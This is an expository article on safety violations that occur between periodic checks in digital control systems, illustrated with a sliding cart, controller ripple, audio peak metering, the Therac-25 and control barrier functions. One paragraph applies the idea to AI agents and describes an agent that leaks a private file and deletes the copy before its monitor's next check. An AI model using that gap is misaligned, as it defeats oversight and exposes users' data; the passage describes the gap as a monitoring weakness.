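# Safety violations between checks: the inter-sample problem in control, verification and AI agents

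## What is an inter-sample violation?

An inter-sample violation is a breach of a safety rule that begins after one check on a system and ends before the next. The system is safe at both checks, so neither detects the breach. The term comes from digital control, in which a computer steers a physical process. The process changes continuously, but the computer measures and corrects it only at separate moments, called sample times. Daş, Welch and colleagues (2025) encountered the problem in *Safe Payload Transfer with Ship-Mounted Cranes* when designing a controller to lower a load from a rocking crane into a tight cylindrical opening. They warn that one standard design method can permit "transient inter-sample violations" because it enforces the safety rule only at the sample times.

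### The vocabulary

The state of a system, x(t), is the set of quantities that describe it at time t, such as position and speed. The trajectory is the path that x(t) follows over time. A safety rule permits some states and forbids the rest, and the permitted states make up the safe set, C. Control theorists often describe C with a barrier function, h(x), which is zero or positive for safe states and negative for unsafe ones. The choice of sign is a convention. *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* (Breeden, Garg and Panagou, 2021) uses h ≤ 0 for safe states, which reverses the inequalities.

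*Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (Bahati, Ong and Ames, 2023) equates the safety of a system with forward invariance, meaning that every trajectory that starts in the set C stays in C, so that x(t) ∈ C for all t ≥ 0. Readings cover only some of those times, so a trajectory can be in C at every reading and still be unsafe because it leaves C between them.

Those instants come from the way a digital controller works, which Nešić and Postoyan describe in their encyclopedia entry *Nonlinear Sampled-Data Systems*. One converter measures the process at times t_k = kT, where k = 0, 1, 2, … and T is the sampling period. A program turns each measurement into a command u(t_k), and a second converter passes the command to the motors or valves. Between updates, a zero-order hold usually keeps the command constant, so u(t) = u(t_k) from t_k until t_{k+1}, while the process continues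 to change.

In these symbols, an inter-sample violation occurs if h(x) ≥ 0 at t_k and again at t_{k+1}, but h(x) < 0 at some time between them. A discrete-time model cannot express this because it calculates each sampled state from the one before and ignores the behaviour between samples, which Nešić and Postoyan count as its main drawback. A proof about such a model therefore covers only the instants t_k.

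A rate bound is a known limit L on how fast a quantity can change, so that |x(t) − x(s)| ≤ L·|t − s| for any two times t and s. Mathematicians call L a Lipschitz constant. Breeden and colleagues derive one for a controlled system by taking the greatest speed, Δ, at which any permitted command can change the state anywhere in the region of interest. While the system remains in that region, its state τ seconds after a sample lies within τΔ of the sampled value, because distance is at most speed times time. Without some such bound, we cannot use a reading to limit where the system may be a moment later.

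### A cart and a forbidden strip

Suppose a cart moves along a straight track at a steady 2 m/s, and software reads its position every 0.1 s. The strip of track from 1.05 m to 1.15 m is off limits. The barrier function h(x) = |x − 1.10| − 0.05 gives the cart's distance in metres from the nearest edge of the strip, and is negative when the cart is inside it.

| Time since first reading | Position | h | Does the software take a reading? |
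|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 1.00 m | +0.05 | yes |
| 0.025 s | 1.05 m | 0 | no |
| 0.05 s | 1.10 m | −0.05 | no |
| 0.075 s | 1.15 m | 0 | no |
| 0.1 s | 1.20 m | +0.05 | yes |

The cart crosses the strip in 0.05 s, and the software records two safe positions, 1.0 m and 1.2 m. The sensor is exact and the software has no bugs.

Whether the software detects a crossing also depends partly on when its clock happens to start. If the clock had started 0.05 s earlier, the readings would have been 0.9 m, 1.1 m and 1.3 m, and the middle one would have shown the cart on the strip. A crossing lasts 0.05 s, half the 0.1 s sampling period, so with a random start the software misses about half of all crossings. *Computer Control*, an overview of the field by Wittenmark, Åström and Årzén, describes this dependence as a general property of sampled systems, in which the same disturbance can produce a different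 response if it is shifted slightly in time.

How often must the software read the position to catch every crossing? A cart moving at speed v crosses a strip of width w in w/v seconds. If the sampling period is longer than that, the whole crossing can fit between two readings. If it is no longer, at least one reading must fall while the cart is on the strip. So the rule is

T ≤ w/v.

For this cart, w/v is 0.1/2 = 0.05 s, which means twice as many readings as before. If T equals w/v exactly, the readings may land on the two edges of the strip, and the rule as written counts those as detections. If the edges count as safe, as they do under h ≥ 0, T must be strictly less than w/v.

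The v in this rule has to be a known top speed. The two readings in the example give an average speed of (1.2 − 1.0)/0.1 = 2 m/s, but the cart may have moved faster for part of the interval. If its motor can reach 4 m/s, the safe choice of T drops to 0.025 s. If the top speed is unknown, no sampling period is guaranteed to be short enough. Thinner obstacles also require a shorter T, in proportion to their width w.

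The rule also covers only complete crossings, since a cart that enters the strip by a millimetre and backs out can do so in far less time than w/v. And it guarantees only detection, which comes too late to keep the cart off the strip. Prevention requires a margin, which is extra distance at each reading to cover what may happen before the next. At 2 m/s and T = 0.1 s, the cart travels 0.2 m between readings. If the controller doesn't act on the reading at 1.0 m because the cart is still 0.05 m short of the strip, its next chance to react is at 1.2 m, on the far side. To keep the cart out, the controller has to stop it at any reading less than 0.2 m short of the strip, and earlier still if braking takes time.

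A rate bound can also rule out brief incursions if the software uses the distances it measures and not just a verdict of safe or unsafe. *ART-TEB*, a path planner for mobile robots (Lee and Kim, 2025), applies such a test between successive positions. Let d₁ and d₂ be the robot's clearances from the nearest obstacle at the two positions, and let ℓ be an upper bound on how far it moves between them. To touch an obstacle on the way, the robot must travel at least d₁ to reach it and at least d₂ from there to the second position. If ℓ < d₁ + d₂, it cannot have done so, and its clearance never fell below (d₁ + d₂ − ℓ)/2. For the cart, (0.05 + 0.05 − 0.2)/2 = −0.05, so the interval fails the test, correctly in this case. But a cart that stood still for most of the interval might fail the same test without any violation if the software knew only its top speed.

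Game programmers call the cart's crossing "tunnelling". Box2D's *Overview*, the manual for a physics engine, warns that moving objects in discrete time steps can cause it. For example, a fast object can be on one side of a thin wall in one step and on the other side in the next. *Convex Collision-Free Regions* (2026) treats tunnelling as inherent in any method that tests for collisions only at separate positions.

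The same inequality appears when the steps are in space. In *An Incremental Sampling and Segmentation-Based Approach for Motion Planning Infeasibility*, Thomas, Mastrogiovanni and Baglietto (2025) check a robot arm on a grid of joint angles. They require that no part of the arm sweep farther between neighboring grid points than the thickness of an obstacle, which is vT < w with the sweep in place of vT. They also require the sweep to be smaller than the gaps between obstacles, so that the grid does not close up real openings. In one of their examples, obstacles cut off a two-jointed arm's start from its goal. A grid with 10° spacing reproduces the separation, but at 30° the separate free regions merge and the grid wrongly indicates that a collision-free path exists.

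### Three different failures

The cart's crossing is a failure of detection because the violation happens between checks. Regular motion can cause the same failure repeatedly, and an oscillation in step with the checks may not show up in them at all. More frequent checks and a rate bound both help, but neither is enough when the problem is how the system uses its readings.

A controller can also cause a violation by holding an outdated command. Suppose the cart's controller sets the speed to 20 × (1.05 − x) metres per second, so that the cart slows as it nears the edge of the strip. If the controller could update continuously, a cart starting at 1.0 m would approach 1.05 m but never reach it. With a zero-order hold and T = 0.1 s, the controller computes a speed of 1 m/s at 1.0 m and holds it for the whole period. The cart crosses the edge after 0.05 s and is at 1.10 m, in the middle of the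 strip, at the next update. This time the controller detects the violation at the update, but only after the held command has caused it. With extra readings during the interval, the controller would have detected the violation sooner, but it could have prevented it only by also issuing new commands.

Bahati and colleagues describe the cause as an error e = x(t_i) − x, the difference between the state at the last sample and the state now. The error is zero at each sample and can grow until the next one. In the example it reaches −0.1 m. Liu, Xiao and Belta (2025), in *Sampling-Aware Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical and Finite-Time Constrained Control*, explain that the system runs open-loop between updates, without feedback, and may leave the safe set even though the controller satisfies its safety condition at every sample. They say the severity of the violation depends on the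 length of the sampling period, how fast the dynamics are and how steeply the barrier function changes. Sampling faster reduces the error but does not remove it, so barrier-function methods for sampled systems add a correction for the interval.

In the remaining kind of failure, the world changes between a check and the action that relies on it. Software engineers call this interval the time-of-check to time-of-use gap. Suppose a sensor reports that the door beside the track is shut, the controller sends the cart forward, and the door swings open 0.05 s later. The reading was correct, and the command was reasonable when the controller sent it. Because the door can move too, knowing the cart's top speed is not enough to bound the risk. A guarantee would also need a limit on how fast the door can open, or a lock that keeps it shut until the cart has passed.

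In control theory terms, the safe set is moving. Daş and colleagues write it as C(t) because the obstacles around their crane's load may shift with the ship. A load that hangs still can become unsafe when something moves towards it.

These failures can occur together, and an accident report may not separate them easily. A cart that hits a door may have had both a stale command and a stale reading of the door. But the remedies differ. More frequent checks address missed violations, while fresher or more cautious commands address the problem of holding a command between updates. If the condition can change after it is checked, the system needs to check it again just before acting or keep it from changing.

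### Why checks come at intervals

An analogue circuit can respond to a process continuously, so the gaps between checks are in a sense a choice. Nešić and Postoyan write that using a computer instead brings lower cost, less wiring, more robust hardware and easier programming. Wittenmark and colleagues add that a computer's calculations do not drift as analogue components do, and that it can solve systems of equations that would be hard to build into a circuit. But a computer needs time in each cycle to measure, calculate and send a command, and it must finish the calculation before its deadline.

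Some checks are slow enough for this to matter a great deal. Thomas and colleagues needed about 58 minutes to build a complete collision map for a four-jointed arm with 36 settings per joint, which is roughly 1.7 million configurations at about two milliseconds each. Communication can also be limited. *Data-driven Dynamic Event-triggered Control* (2024) gives the examples of aircraft that must stay hidden, planetary rovers short of power and underwater vehicles with little energy to spare. *Hierarchical Event-Triggered Systems* (2024) notes that even with a free channel, frequent changes of command can be undesirable because of the limits of the actuators, the devices that carry out the commands.

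Monitors also check AI agents at intervals. An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by repeatedly observing, deciding and calling tools. A tool call asks other software to carry out an operation, such as running a command or clicking a button. A monitor, which may be a person, a program or another model, usually examines the agent at a tool call or a finished output. Each such moment is a checkpoint and corresponds to a sample in the cart example. Suppose an agent runs a script that copies a private file to a public folder, waits a minute and deletes the copy. A monitor that compares the folder before and after the call finds no difference, although anyone could have downloaded the file in that minute. The cart's other failures have counterparts too. A long script keeps executing instructions that the agent wrote before it started, and an agent may click where a button stood in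 its last screenshot after the page has changed. It is harder to find a counterpart to the cart's top speed, because a tool call of a few words can delete one file or a million, and its length doesn't indicate which.

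## What can checks at separate instants miss?

Without a limit such as the cart's top speed, no number of safe readings can rule out a violation between them. To see why, let d(t) be a system's clearance, meaning its distance from the safety limit, with d < 0 for a violation. Suppose a sensor reads the clearance at times t₁, t₂, …, tₙ and gets a positive value every time. Draw any smooth curve p(t) through those values, and subtract a term that is zero at each reading:

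d(t) = p(t) − A(t − t₁)²(t − t₂)² ⋯ (t − tₙ)².

The new curve is as smooth as the old one and passes through the same readings, because one of the factors is zero at each of them. Between readings the product is positive, so a large enough A takes the curve below zero at any moment we choose there. The squares also leave the slope unchanged at each reading, so a sensor that measured speed as well as position would record the same values for both curves. Using fourth powers instead would also leave the acceleration unchanged at each reading, so adding an accelerometer would not reveal the dip either.

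An extra reading only adds another factor. A dip of a given depth in a shorter gap does require higher speeds and accelerations, and at some point nobody would believe that a real machine had moved that way. But that judgment depends on knowledge of motors, masses and brakes, which the readings do not contain.

Safe readings are still evidence, though not proof. A system that was unsafe 0.3% of the time would have only about a 5% chance of passing 1,000 checks at random moments, so 1,000 safe results are good evidence that the true share is lower. However, a share just below 0.3% could still allow almost 11 seconds of unsafe operation per hour, and the cart crossed the forbidden strip in only 0.05 seconds.

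### A brake that stops too late

Ordinary braking can produce a hidden dip. Suppose a cart is 0.1 m from a line that it must not cross and approaches it at 1 m/s. The controller applies a constant deceleration of 4 m/s² and keeps applying it, so the cart stops and then backs away. Its clearance in metres is

d(t) = 0.1 − t + 2t².

Software that reads the position every half second gets 0.1 m at both t = 0 and t = 0.5, as it would if the cart had stood still. But d(0.25) = 0.1 − 0.25 + 0.125 = −0.025, so the cart stopped 2.5 cm past the line. It was over the line from 0.138 s to 0.362 s, nearly half the interval.

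If the software also measured speed, it would record 1 m/s towards the line and then 1 m/s away from it. The cart must therefore have turned round between the readings, but working out where also requires the strength of the brake. Stopping from speed v with deceleration a takes a distance of v²/(2a), which here is 1/8 = 0.125 m. The cart was only 0.1 m from the line at the first reading, so the software could have predicted the violation from that reading.

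Reading the position every 0.2 s would have caught this overrun but could still miss a brief crossing, as in the forbidden strip example. With a slightly stronger brake, 4.9 m/s², the cart crosses the line by 2 mm and is back within 0.06 s, so the whole crossing could fall between two readings. A known limit on acceleration would limit how far the cart could cross between readings, but the check would then need a safety margin.

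### Oscillations in step with the clock

Some motions go undetected however long the checks continue. The function sin(πt/T) is zero at t = 0, T, 2T and so on. With T = 0.1 s, it describes a vibration of five cycles per second that passes through its midpoint at every check. A position sensor would record only zeros whether the object vibrated by a millimetre, by a metre or not at all.

Even an exact model of the system may not help here. A weight on a spring that swings at this frequency completes half a cycle in each sampling period, so its position (measured from the midpoint) and its velocity both change sign from one reading to the next. If one position reading is p, the next ones are −p, p, −p and so on, whatever the velocity was. When p is zero, every reading is zero, and even an engineer who knows the spring and the weight perfectly cannot work out the size of the swing.

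*Sample-based observability of linear discrete-time systems* (2022) calls a sampling period pathological if the sampled system loses the original's observability or controllability. A system is observable if its outputs are enough to work out its state, and controllable if its inputs can steer it to any state. With one sensor and one motor, the weight loses both properties. If the motor's force stays constant between updates, its effects on position and velocity keep the same ratio from one update to the next, so the controller cannot adjust them independently.

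The standard test for pathological periods goes back to Rudolf Kalman, B. L. Ho and Kumpati Narendra in 1963. It uses the eigenvalues of the system, the numbers λ for which the system has a natural motion proportional to e^{λt}. The real part of λ gives the rate of growth or decay, and the imaginary part gives the frequency. Sampling preserves observability and controllability if, for every pair of eigenvalues λ_p and λ_q,

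(λ_p − λ_q)T ≠ 2πiℓ for ℓ = ±1, ±2, …

For observability, Babaali and Egerstedt, in *Pathwise Observability Through Arithmetic Progressions and Non-Pathological Sampling*, call this the Kalman–Bertram criterion.

The condition exists because a natural motion with eigenvalue λ is multiplied by e^{λT} from one sample to the next. If two different motions have the same multiplier, a single sensor may be unable to separate them. *Using delays for prescribed-time static output feedback stabilization* (2026) shows in its proof that two multipliers are equal only when the difference between the eigenvalues, times the period T, is an integer multiple of 2πi. An oscillator of frequency π/T has eigenvalues iπ/T and −iπ/T. Their difference times T is 2πi, which violates the condition with ℓ = 1. Both multipliers equal −1, so the weight's readings change sign from one sample to the next.

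The NPTEL course notes *Controllability, Observability and Stability of Discrete Time Systems*, from an Indian online university teaching programme, point out that sampling can cause this loss only in systems that oscillate. For a vibration of five cycles per second, the pathological sampling periods are 0.1 s, 0.2 s, 0.3 s and so on. Any period shorter than 0.1 s avoids them, provided the engineer has not overlooked a faster vibration.

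A near match between the clock and the vibration also causes trouble. With T = 0.099 s, reading number k has size sin(0.01πk) times the amplitude. The first ten readings, which take about a second, never exceed a third of the true amplitude, and the full swing does not appear until about five seconds have passed. Irregular timing prevents this pattern, and *Intermittent Kalman Filtering* (Park and Sahai, 2013) uses random shifts in the sampling times for this purpose.

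### Ripple under an apparently perfect controller

A controller can create an oscillation that doesn't appear in its readings. *Explicit Conditions for Ripple-Free Dead-Beat Control* (Karybakas and Barbargires, 1996) studies deadbeat controllers, which bring the error to zero in a finite number of steps and hold it there. The usual definition of deadbeat concerns the error only at the samples, so the output may continue to oscillate between them. Engineers call this oscillation ripple.

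NPTEL's *Deadbeat Response Design* gives an example in which the plant (the process under control) behaves like a simple motor. Its output y responds to the command u according to y″ + 2y′ = 2u, and the controller must move y from 0 to 1. The controller does this in one sampling period, and every later sample is exactly 1.

The rounded coefficients in the example match a sampling period of about 0.1 s, which lets us calculate the output between samples. The controller starts with a command of 107. At the first sample the output is 1, as intended, but it is still rising at 19 units per second. The next command, −187, brings it back to 1 at the second sample, where it is falling at 18 units per second. Between these two samples it peaks at about 1.47, and in the following interval it drops to about 0.56. The swings shrink by only 6% per sample. If the safety limit were 1.2, the output would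 exceed it seven times in the first 1.4 seconds, even though every reading would be 1.

The ripple comes from a feature of the sampled plant called a zero. NPTEL's plant has one near −0.9, so commands proportional to 1, −0.9, 0.81, −0.73 and so on can leave the samples unchanged while moving the plant between them. The controller cancels the zero, which makes its commands settle into this alternating sequence. Karybakas and Barbargires show that negative zeros in general can make the commands oscillate, and derive design conditions that remove the oscillation.

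Removing the ripple for this motor takes one more sampling period. NPTEL gives a formula, due to H. P. Sirisena, for a controller that leaves the zero in place. With this controller, the output is 0.52 at the first sample and 1 at the second, where its speed is zero, and it stays at 1. Another example in the course also removes the ripple by allowing four periods instead of three.

Faster sampling does not solve this problem. As T shrinks, the first peak in the motor example rises towards 1.5, and the commands grow without limit. *Multirate Digital Signal Processing via Sampled-Data H-infinity Optimization* (2013) warns that designs based only on the samples can produce very large ripples even when the sampling period is very small. An extra set of readings may also miss the ripples. *A QFT approach to robust dual-rate control systems* (2020) describes a controller whose step response looks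 correct at both its slow and its fast sampling rates, but whose output ripples at 23.6 radians per second. This is exactly π/T for the fast rate, and therefore the frequency of the hidden sine wave.

This can also happen when the readings change. In *Állapot-visszacsatolással szabályozott rendszerek mintavételközi dinamikája*, a Hungarian paper on how controlled systems behave between samples, Haba and Budai (2025) simulate a frictionless mass that a controller moves from position 1 to position 0. The first seven readings, taken one time unit apart, are 1, 0.55, 0.21, 0.14, 0.040, 0.039 and 0.004, which look like a smooth approach to 0. But the equations of motion show that the mass dips to −0.015 between the last two. If 0 were the safety limit, the mass would have crossed it then, but no reading is negative until t = 8, when the position is −0.002.

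Haba and Budai recover the path between two readings from the readings themselves. They can do this because they know the mass, the force and the controller exactly, and because their sampling period is not pathological for this system. They leave the effect of measurement errors to further work. They also simulate a controller that brings both position and velocity to zero in two steps. There is no ripple after that, because a mass at rest with no force on it stays where it is.

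Spacecraft engineers have encountered ripple in a system with an explicit speed limit. In *Waypoint Following Dynamics of a Quaternion Error Feedback Attitude Control System*, Karpenko, Halverson and Besser (2020) simulated a fast turn for NASA's Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter, which must not rotate faster than 0.13 degrees per second about any axis. The turn requires a list of target orientations. Storing a target for each of the control system's five updates per second would take more than 3,500 commands, nearly half of a typical spacecraft's command storage. Storing one target for every 10 seconds of the turn would take only about 70.

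With the shorter list the orientation of the spacecraft still looked acceptable, but its rate of rotation rippled. The discrete-time model did not predict this. To find the ripple, Karpenko and colleagues calculated the output at shifted times (k + m)T, for values of m between 0 and 1, and looked for the largest result. They obtained these peaks for a single axis:

| Time for which each command is held | Peak rate, degrees per second |
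|---|---|
| 10 s | 0.268 |
| 5 s | 0.156 |
| 2 s | 0.134 |
| 1 s | 0.132 |
| 0.2 s | 0.131 |

A rate of twice the limit could trigger the flight software's monitors and put the satellite into safe mode, a protective state that would interrupt the turn. This ripple shrinks with more frequent commands, unlike the deadbeat ripple, because the spacecraft's controller does not force the output to be exact at each target. Karpenko and colleagues propose sending 50 numbers that describe the whole curve, from which the spacecraft would calculate a new target every 0.2 s.

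### Do the samples fix a band-limited signal?

According to the sampling theorem, samples determine a signal completely if it is band-limited, meaning that it contains no frequencies at or above half the sampling rate. This condition excludes sin(πt/T), whose frequency is exactly half the sampling rate. An engineer can calculate a band-limited signal at any moment between samples, but the largest sample may still be smaller than the signal's largest value.

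Audio engineers face this problem when they measure how close a digital recording comes to overload. Most digital meters show the largest sample, but the true peak usually lies between samples, according to the International Telecommunication Union's standard BS.1770, *Algorithms to measure audio programme loudness and true-peak audio level* (2023). The same analogue recording can therefore give a different peak reading each time someone digitises it. A signal can also overload later equipment even if none of its samples comes close to the limit.

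A steady tone at a quarter of the sampling rate gets four samples per cycle, and a peak meter's reading depends on where in the cycle they fall. If two samples fall on the crest and trough and the other two on zero crossings, the reading is correct. If all four fall midway between the zero crossings and the crest or trough, each has a magnitude of only 0.707 times the true amplitude. The meter then reads about 3 dB too low, since 20 log₁₀(0.707) ≈ −3.

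The standard's remedy is to calculate extra values between the samples. For a recording with 48,000 samples per second, the meter inserts three zeros after each sample and applies a filter that removes the frequencies the original could not have contained. This reconstructs the waveform at 192,000 points per second, and the meter takes the largest. The true peak may still fall between two of the new points, but by no more than half the new, shorter interval. For a tone at a fraction f of the original sampling rate and an n-fold increase in points, ITU gives the worst error in decibels as

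20 log₁₀ cos(πf/n).

With no added points (n = 1) and f = 1/4, this gives the 3 dB error. With n = 1 and f = 1/2, as with the hidden sine wave, the cosine is zero and the standard describes the possible error as "almost infinite". Four-fold oversampling reduces the worst error at f = 1/2 to 0.688 dB, so the true peak can be about 8% higher than the reading. Eight-fold oversampling reduces the error to 0.169 dB, and 32-fold to 0.010 dB.

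These extra points involve no new measurements. They are useful because the engineer knows that filters in the recording equipment have removed any higher frequencies from the signal. This works for sound because people will hear the filtered signal. A filter on a cart's position sensor would also produce a band-limited record, but it would not slow the cart, so a brief excursion would still happen on the track but disappear from the data. The theorem also assumes an endless series of samples. In a short record, the values between samples also depend on the missing samples from before and after the record.

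### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) document six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. They trace three of the overdoses to two software faults, each of which left a gap in the machine's checks.

The machine could treat patients with electrons or, for deeper tissue, with X-rays. Each mode needed its own beam settings and its own position of a turntable in the beam's path. Once the operator had typed a mode and an energy, the software looked up the beam settings and then took about 8 seconds to set the bending magnets. During that time it repeatedly ran a delay routine. Leveson and Turner explain that the routine checked for edits only while a flag was on, and that it switched the flag off during its first run. For the rest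 of the 8 seconds, the software that had chosen the beam settings ignored any change the operator made.

In March 1986, an experienced operator at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray by habit, moved the cursor up, changed the entry to "e" for electron and returned to the bottom of the screen. She did this within the 8 seconds. The software recorded that the cursor had reached the bottom line, but not whether it had since left and come back, so the beam settings remained those for X-rays. Another part of the program used the new entry to position the turntable for electrons. Apparently no check compared the beam settings with the turntable position.

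The patient was due to receive 180 rads, but later simulations of the accident gave 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second, according to Leveson and Turner. He died five months after the accident. AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day after the March accident without reproducing the fault, and in April the same sequence of edits led to another fatal overdose at Tyler. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked through the steps with the operator and found that the fault appeared only when someone edited the prescription quickly. An AECL engineer could not reproduce it until Hager explained this.

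In both the Tyler fault and the cart's crossing, the change began and ended between two checks. But the cart was safe again by the next reading, whereas the Therac-25 stayed unsafe until it fired. One comparison of the beam settings with the turntable, just before the beam came on, would have detected the mismatch.

In January 1987 a different fault caused an overdose in Yakima, Washington. While the machine was getting ready, it ran a set-up routine several hundred times, and each run added one to a counter. Another routine checked the turntable only if the counter was not zero. The counter was a single byte, which can hold numbers only up to 255, so on every 256th run it returned to zero and the software skipped the check. Leveson and Turner report that the operator pressed the "set" button just as the counter returned to zero, with the turntable still in the position for aligning the patient.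 The patient was prescribed 86 rads in total and may have received 8,000 to 10,000. He died that April from complications related to the overdose. AECL corrected the fault by making each run set the counter to a fixed nonzero value instead of adding one.

Leveson and Turner caution against blaming the accidents on these two errors alone. They give more weight to poor software engineering and to the decision to rely on software for protection that earlier models had provided in hardware. The Therac-25's dose monitor, for instance, needed three high readings in a row, which took 0.3 s, before it cut off the beam. AECL later changed it to stop the beam after a single high pulse and added an independent circuit that did the same. The older Therac-20 also contained the Tyler fault. Students practising on one at the University of Chicago triggered the fault with unusual edits as often as three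 times a week. The machine's protective circuits kept the beam off, and the only consequences were blown fuses and tripped breakers.

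## How can a controller that acts only at intervals stay safe between them?

A controller that updates at intervals can stay safe between updates if, at each update, it obeys a stricter rule than continuous feedback would require. The extra strictness has to cover anything that could go wrong before the next update. Engineers calculate it from bounds on how fast the system can change, and the result depends heavily on which bound they choose. For one simulated robot, two valid calculations of the same quantity differ by a factor of 10⁵¹.

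### The barrier condition

Let ḣ be the rate at which the barrier function h changes along the trajectory. A controller with continuous feedback keeps the system safe if at every moment

ḣ ≥ −α(h),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The simplest choice is α(h) = ch, with a constant gain c. Then h may fall, but only at a rate proportional to what is left of it, so h(t) ≥ h(0)e^{−ct}. A quantity that starts positive and decays no faster than this never becomes negative, which is forward invariance.

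On the boundary of the safe set, where h = 0, the condition reduces to ḣ ≥ 0, so the trajectory cannot head outwards. Mitio Nagumo proved in 1942 that, for well-behaved systems, this requirement at the boundary is enough to keep the trajectory in the safe set. The barrier condition is stricter because it also limits how fast the trajectory can approach the boundary from inside. Bahati and colleagues use this extra strictness to handle errors.

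In many machines, h changes at the rate ḣ = a(x) + b(x)u, where b(x) measures how strongly the command u affects h in state x. The barrier condition is then a linear inequality in u, so software can quickly find the permitted command closest to the one a driver or planner asked for. Engineers call such software a safety filter.

Suppose a cart is moving toward a wall a distance d away, and its controller can choose any speed u up to 2 m/s. With h = d, we have ḣ = −u, and a gain of 5 per second gives the rule u ≤ 5d. The cart may travel at 2 m/s when it is 0.4 m from the wall, but only at 0.5 m/s when it is 0.1 m away.

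### What holding the command does

Now suppose the controller updates every 0.1 s and holds its command in between. At 0.2 m from the wall it may choose 1 m/s. After 0.05 s the cart is at 0.15 m and still moving at 1 m/s, though the rule permits only 0.75 m/s there. This breaks the barrier condition, but the cart never reaches the wall because it covers only half the remaining distance in each period (5d × 0.1). With the gain of 20 from the earlier example of a held command, it would cover twice the remaining distance and crash. A controller can therefore break the barrier condition between samples without breaking the safety rule, and the methods below differ in which of the two they protect.

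Bahati and colleagues work out how much a held command can cost in general, given the hold error e between the last sampled state and the present one. Suppose the controller's output changes by at most L_k per unit of change in the state, and |b(x)| never exceeds λ. Then the outdated command can lower ḣ by at most L_kλ‖e‖, so

ḣ ≥ −α(h) − L_kλ‖e‖.

If the state's speed is at most B, then ‖e‖ ≤ BT.

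At the boundary the right-hand side is now negative, so the trajectory can leak out of the safe set, though not far. Consider the enlarged set h ≥ −s, for some small s > 0. On its edge, −α(−s) is positive and pushes h back up. If the push is at least as large as the possible loss, h cannot fall any further, which happens when

T ≤ −α(−s)/(L_kλB).

The constants λ and B must hold on the enlarged set too, so Bahati and colleagues also assume that the level curves of h just below zero lie near the boundary. Control theorists call the result practical safety, which means that the system may leave the safe set, but sampling fast enough keeps it as close to the set as the designer likes.

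For the cart with gain 20, the formula allows an overshoot as large as the hold error, 0.1 m in the earlier example, but the actual overshoot was 0.05 m. In a cruise-control simulation by Bahati and colleagues that started exactly on the boundary, the ordinary controller violated the rule at every sampling frequency they show. *Power System CBFs* (2026) proves a similar result for electricity grids, where holding a command enlarges the set by an amount proportional to the time step. A brief overshoot may be tolerable for a temperature limit, but not for a wall. One remedy is to aim for a smaller set, h ≥ s, so that the enlarged set is the one the designer wanted.

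### A stronger push near the boundary

Bahati and colleagues prefer to keep the original set and change the controller. They add a term to the original controller k_nom:

k(x) = k_nom(x) + b(x)ᵀ/ε.

The new term always pushes in the direction that raises h, and a smaller ε makes it push harder. The controller holds this term between samples as well, so it also goes out of date. If b changes by at most M per unit of state, the rate of change of h satisfies

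ḣ ≥ −α(h) + |b(x)| · (|b(x)|/ε − (L_k + M/ε)‖e‖).

The first term in the brackets is the benefit of the push. The other is the damage from holding both the original command and the push. Let μ > 0 be a lower bound on |b(x)| near the boundary. Since ‖e‖ ≤ BT, the benefit exceeds the damage if

T < μ/(B(εL_k + M)),

and then no trajectory can cross the boundary, between samples or at them.

For the cart at the wall, b = −1 everywhere, so μ = 1 and M = 0. With L_k = 5, B = 2 m/s and T = 0.1 s, the bound requires ε < 1. The controller must therefore subtract slightly more than 1 m/s from its usual speed, so the cart comes to rest just over 0.2 m from the wall. A very small ε would allow larger commands, which would raise B and offset part of the benefit.

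The proof requires the system's own motion f, the command's effect g on that motion, and the controller to be Lipschitz continuous. It also requires bounds on b, b's rate of change and the speed of the state. A further theorem extends the barrier condition from the boundary to the whole safe set, with α replaced by (1 + r)α for some r > 0. This requires h to be at least some h_min > 0 away from the boundary, and T must also be less than rα(h_min)/(λB(L_k + M/ε)). The published formula omits B, although the final step of the theorem's proof requires it.

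The assumption most likely to fail is that |b(x)| ≥ μ on the boundary, meaning that the command can always move h there. In the cruise-control example, b is proportional to the car's speed, so the assumption holds while the car is moving. *Preventing Inactive CBF Safety Filters Caused by Incorrect Relative Degree Assumptions* (Brunke, Zhou and Schoellig, 2025) shows that it fails for many ordinary machines. The boundary of a smooth, bounded safe set faces every direction, so if the commands act in fewer directions than the state has, they have no immediate effect on h at some points on the boundary.

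In their example, the safe set of a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, is an ellipse in height and vertical speed. At the top of the ellipse the vertical speed is zero, and a change in thrust has no immediate effect on h. The barrier condition therefore doesn't restrict the thrust, and if the filter approves full thrust there and holds it for one period, the drone leaves the safe set. The filter acts again once the drone is further out and brings it back, and the cycle can repeat as rapid chatter.

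Brunke and colleagues replace the ellipse with the overlap of two larger ones, centred on different vertical speeds, so that at every point the thrust affects at least one of the two barrier functions. They tested both designs on a real quadrotor at 60 updates per second. It oscillated and left the safe set with one barrier function but stayed inside with two.

### Two ways to calculate a margin

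Breeden and colleagues leave the controller's form open and tighten the condition that it must satisfy at each sample. With their signs reversed to match h ≥ 0 for safe states, the condition is

ḣ(x_k, u_k) ≥ −α(h(x_k)) + ν,

where x_k is the sampled state, u_k is the command that the controller will hold, and ν is what they call the controller margin. The question is how large ν must be.

One answer keeps the barrier condition true throughout the interval. Let q = ḣ + α(h), so that the condition is simply q ≥ 0. The controller makes q at least ν at the sample. If q can change by at most l per unit of state, and the state moves at most TΔ before the next sample, where Δ is its top speed, then q never falls below ν − lTΔ. It is therefore enough to set

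ν = lTΔ.

The constant l is the sum of the Lipschitz constants of a(x), b(x) and α(h), with the one for b(x) multiplied by the largest command. An older method, which Breeden and colleagues take from work on robotic grasping, instead bounds the movement of the state by an exponential and gives ν = (lΔ/l₂)(e^{l₂T} − 1), where l₂ is l without the α(h) term.

The other answer lets the barrier condition fail between samples and protects only h ≥ 0. Let η ≥ 0 bound the downward acceleration of h, so that −ḧ ≤ η while the controller holds u_k. At time τ after the sample,

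h(t_k + τ) ≥ h(x_k) + ḣ(x_k, u_k)τ − ½ητ².

Now choose a number γ between 0 and 1 and require

ḣ(x_k, u_k) ≥ −(γ/T)h(x_k) + ½Tη.

Substituting this into the line above gives

h(t_k + τ) ≥ (1 − γτ/T)h(x_k) + ½ητ(T − τ).

For τ between 0 and T, neither term can be negative, so h stays at or above zero for the whole interval. The margin ½Tη raises the starting slope just enough to offset the worst possible curvature. Breeden and colleagues prove that this margin is never more than half the Lipschitz margin.

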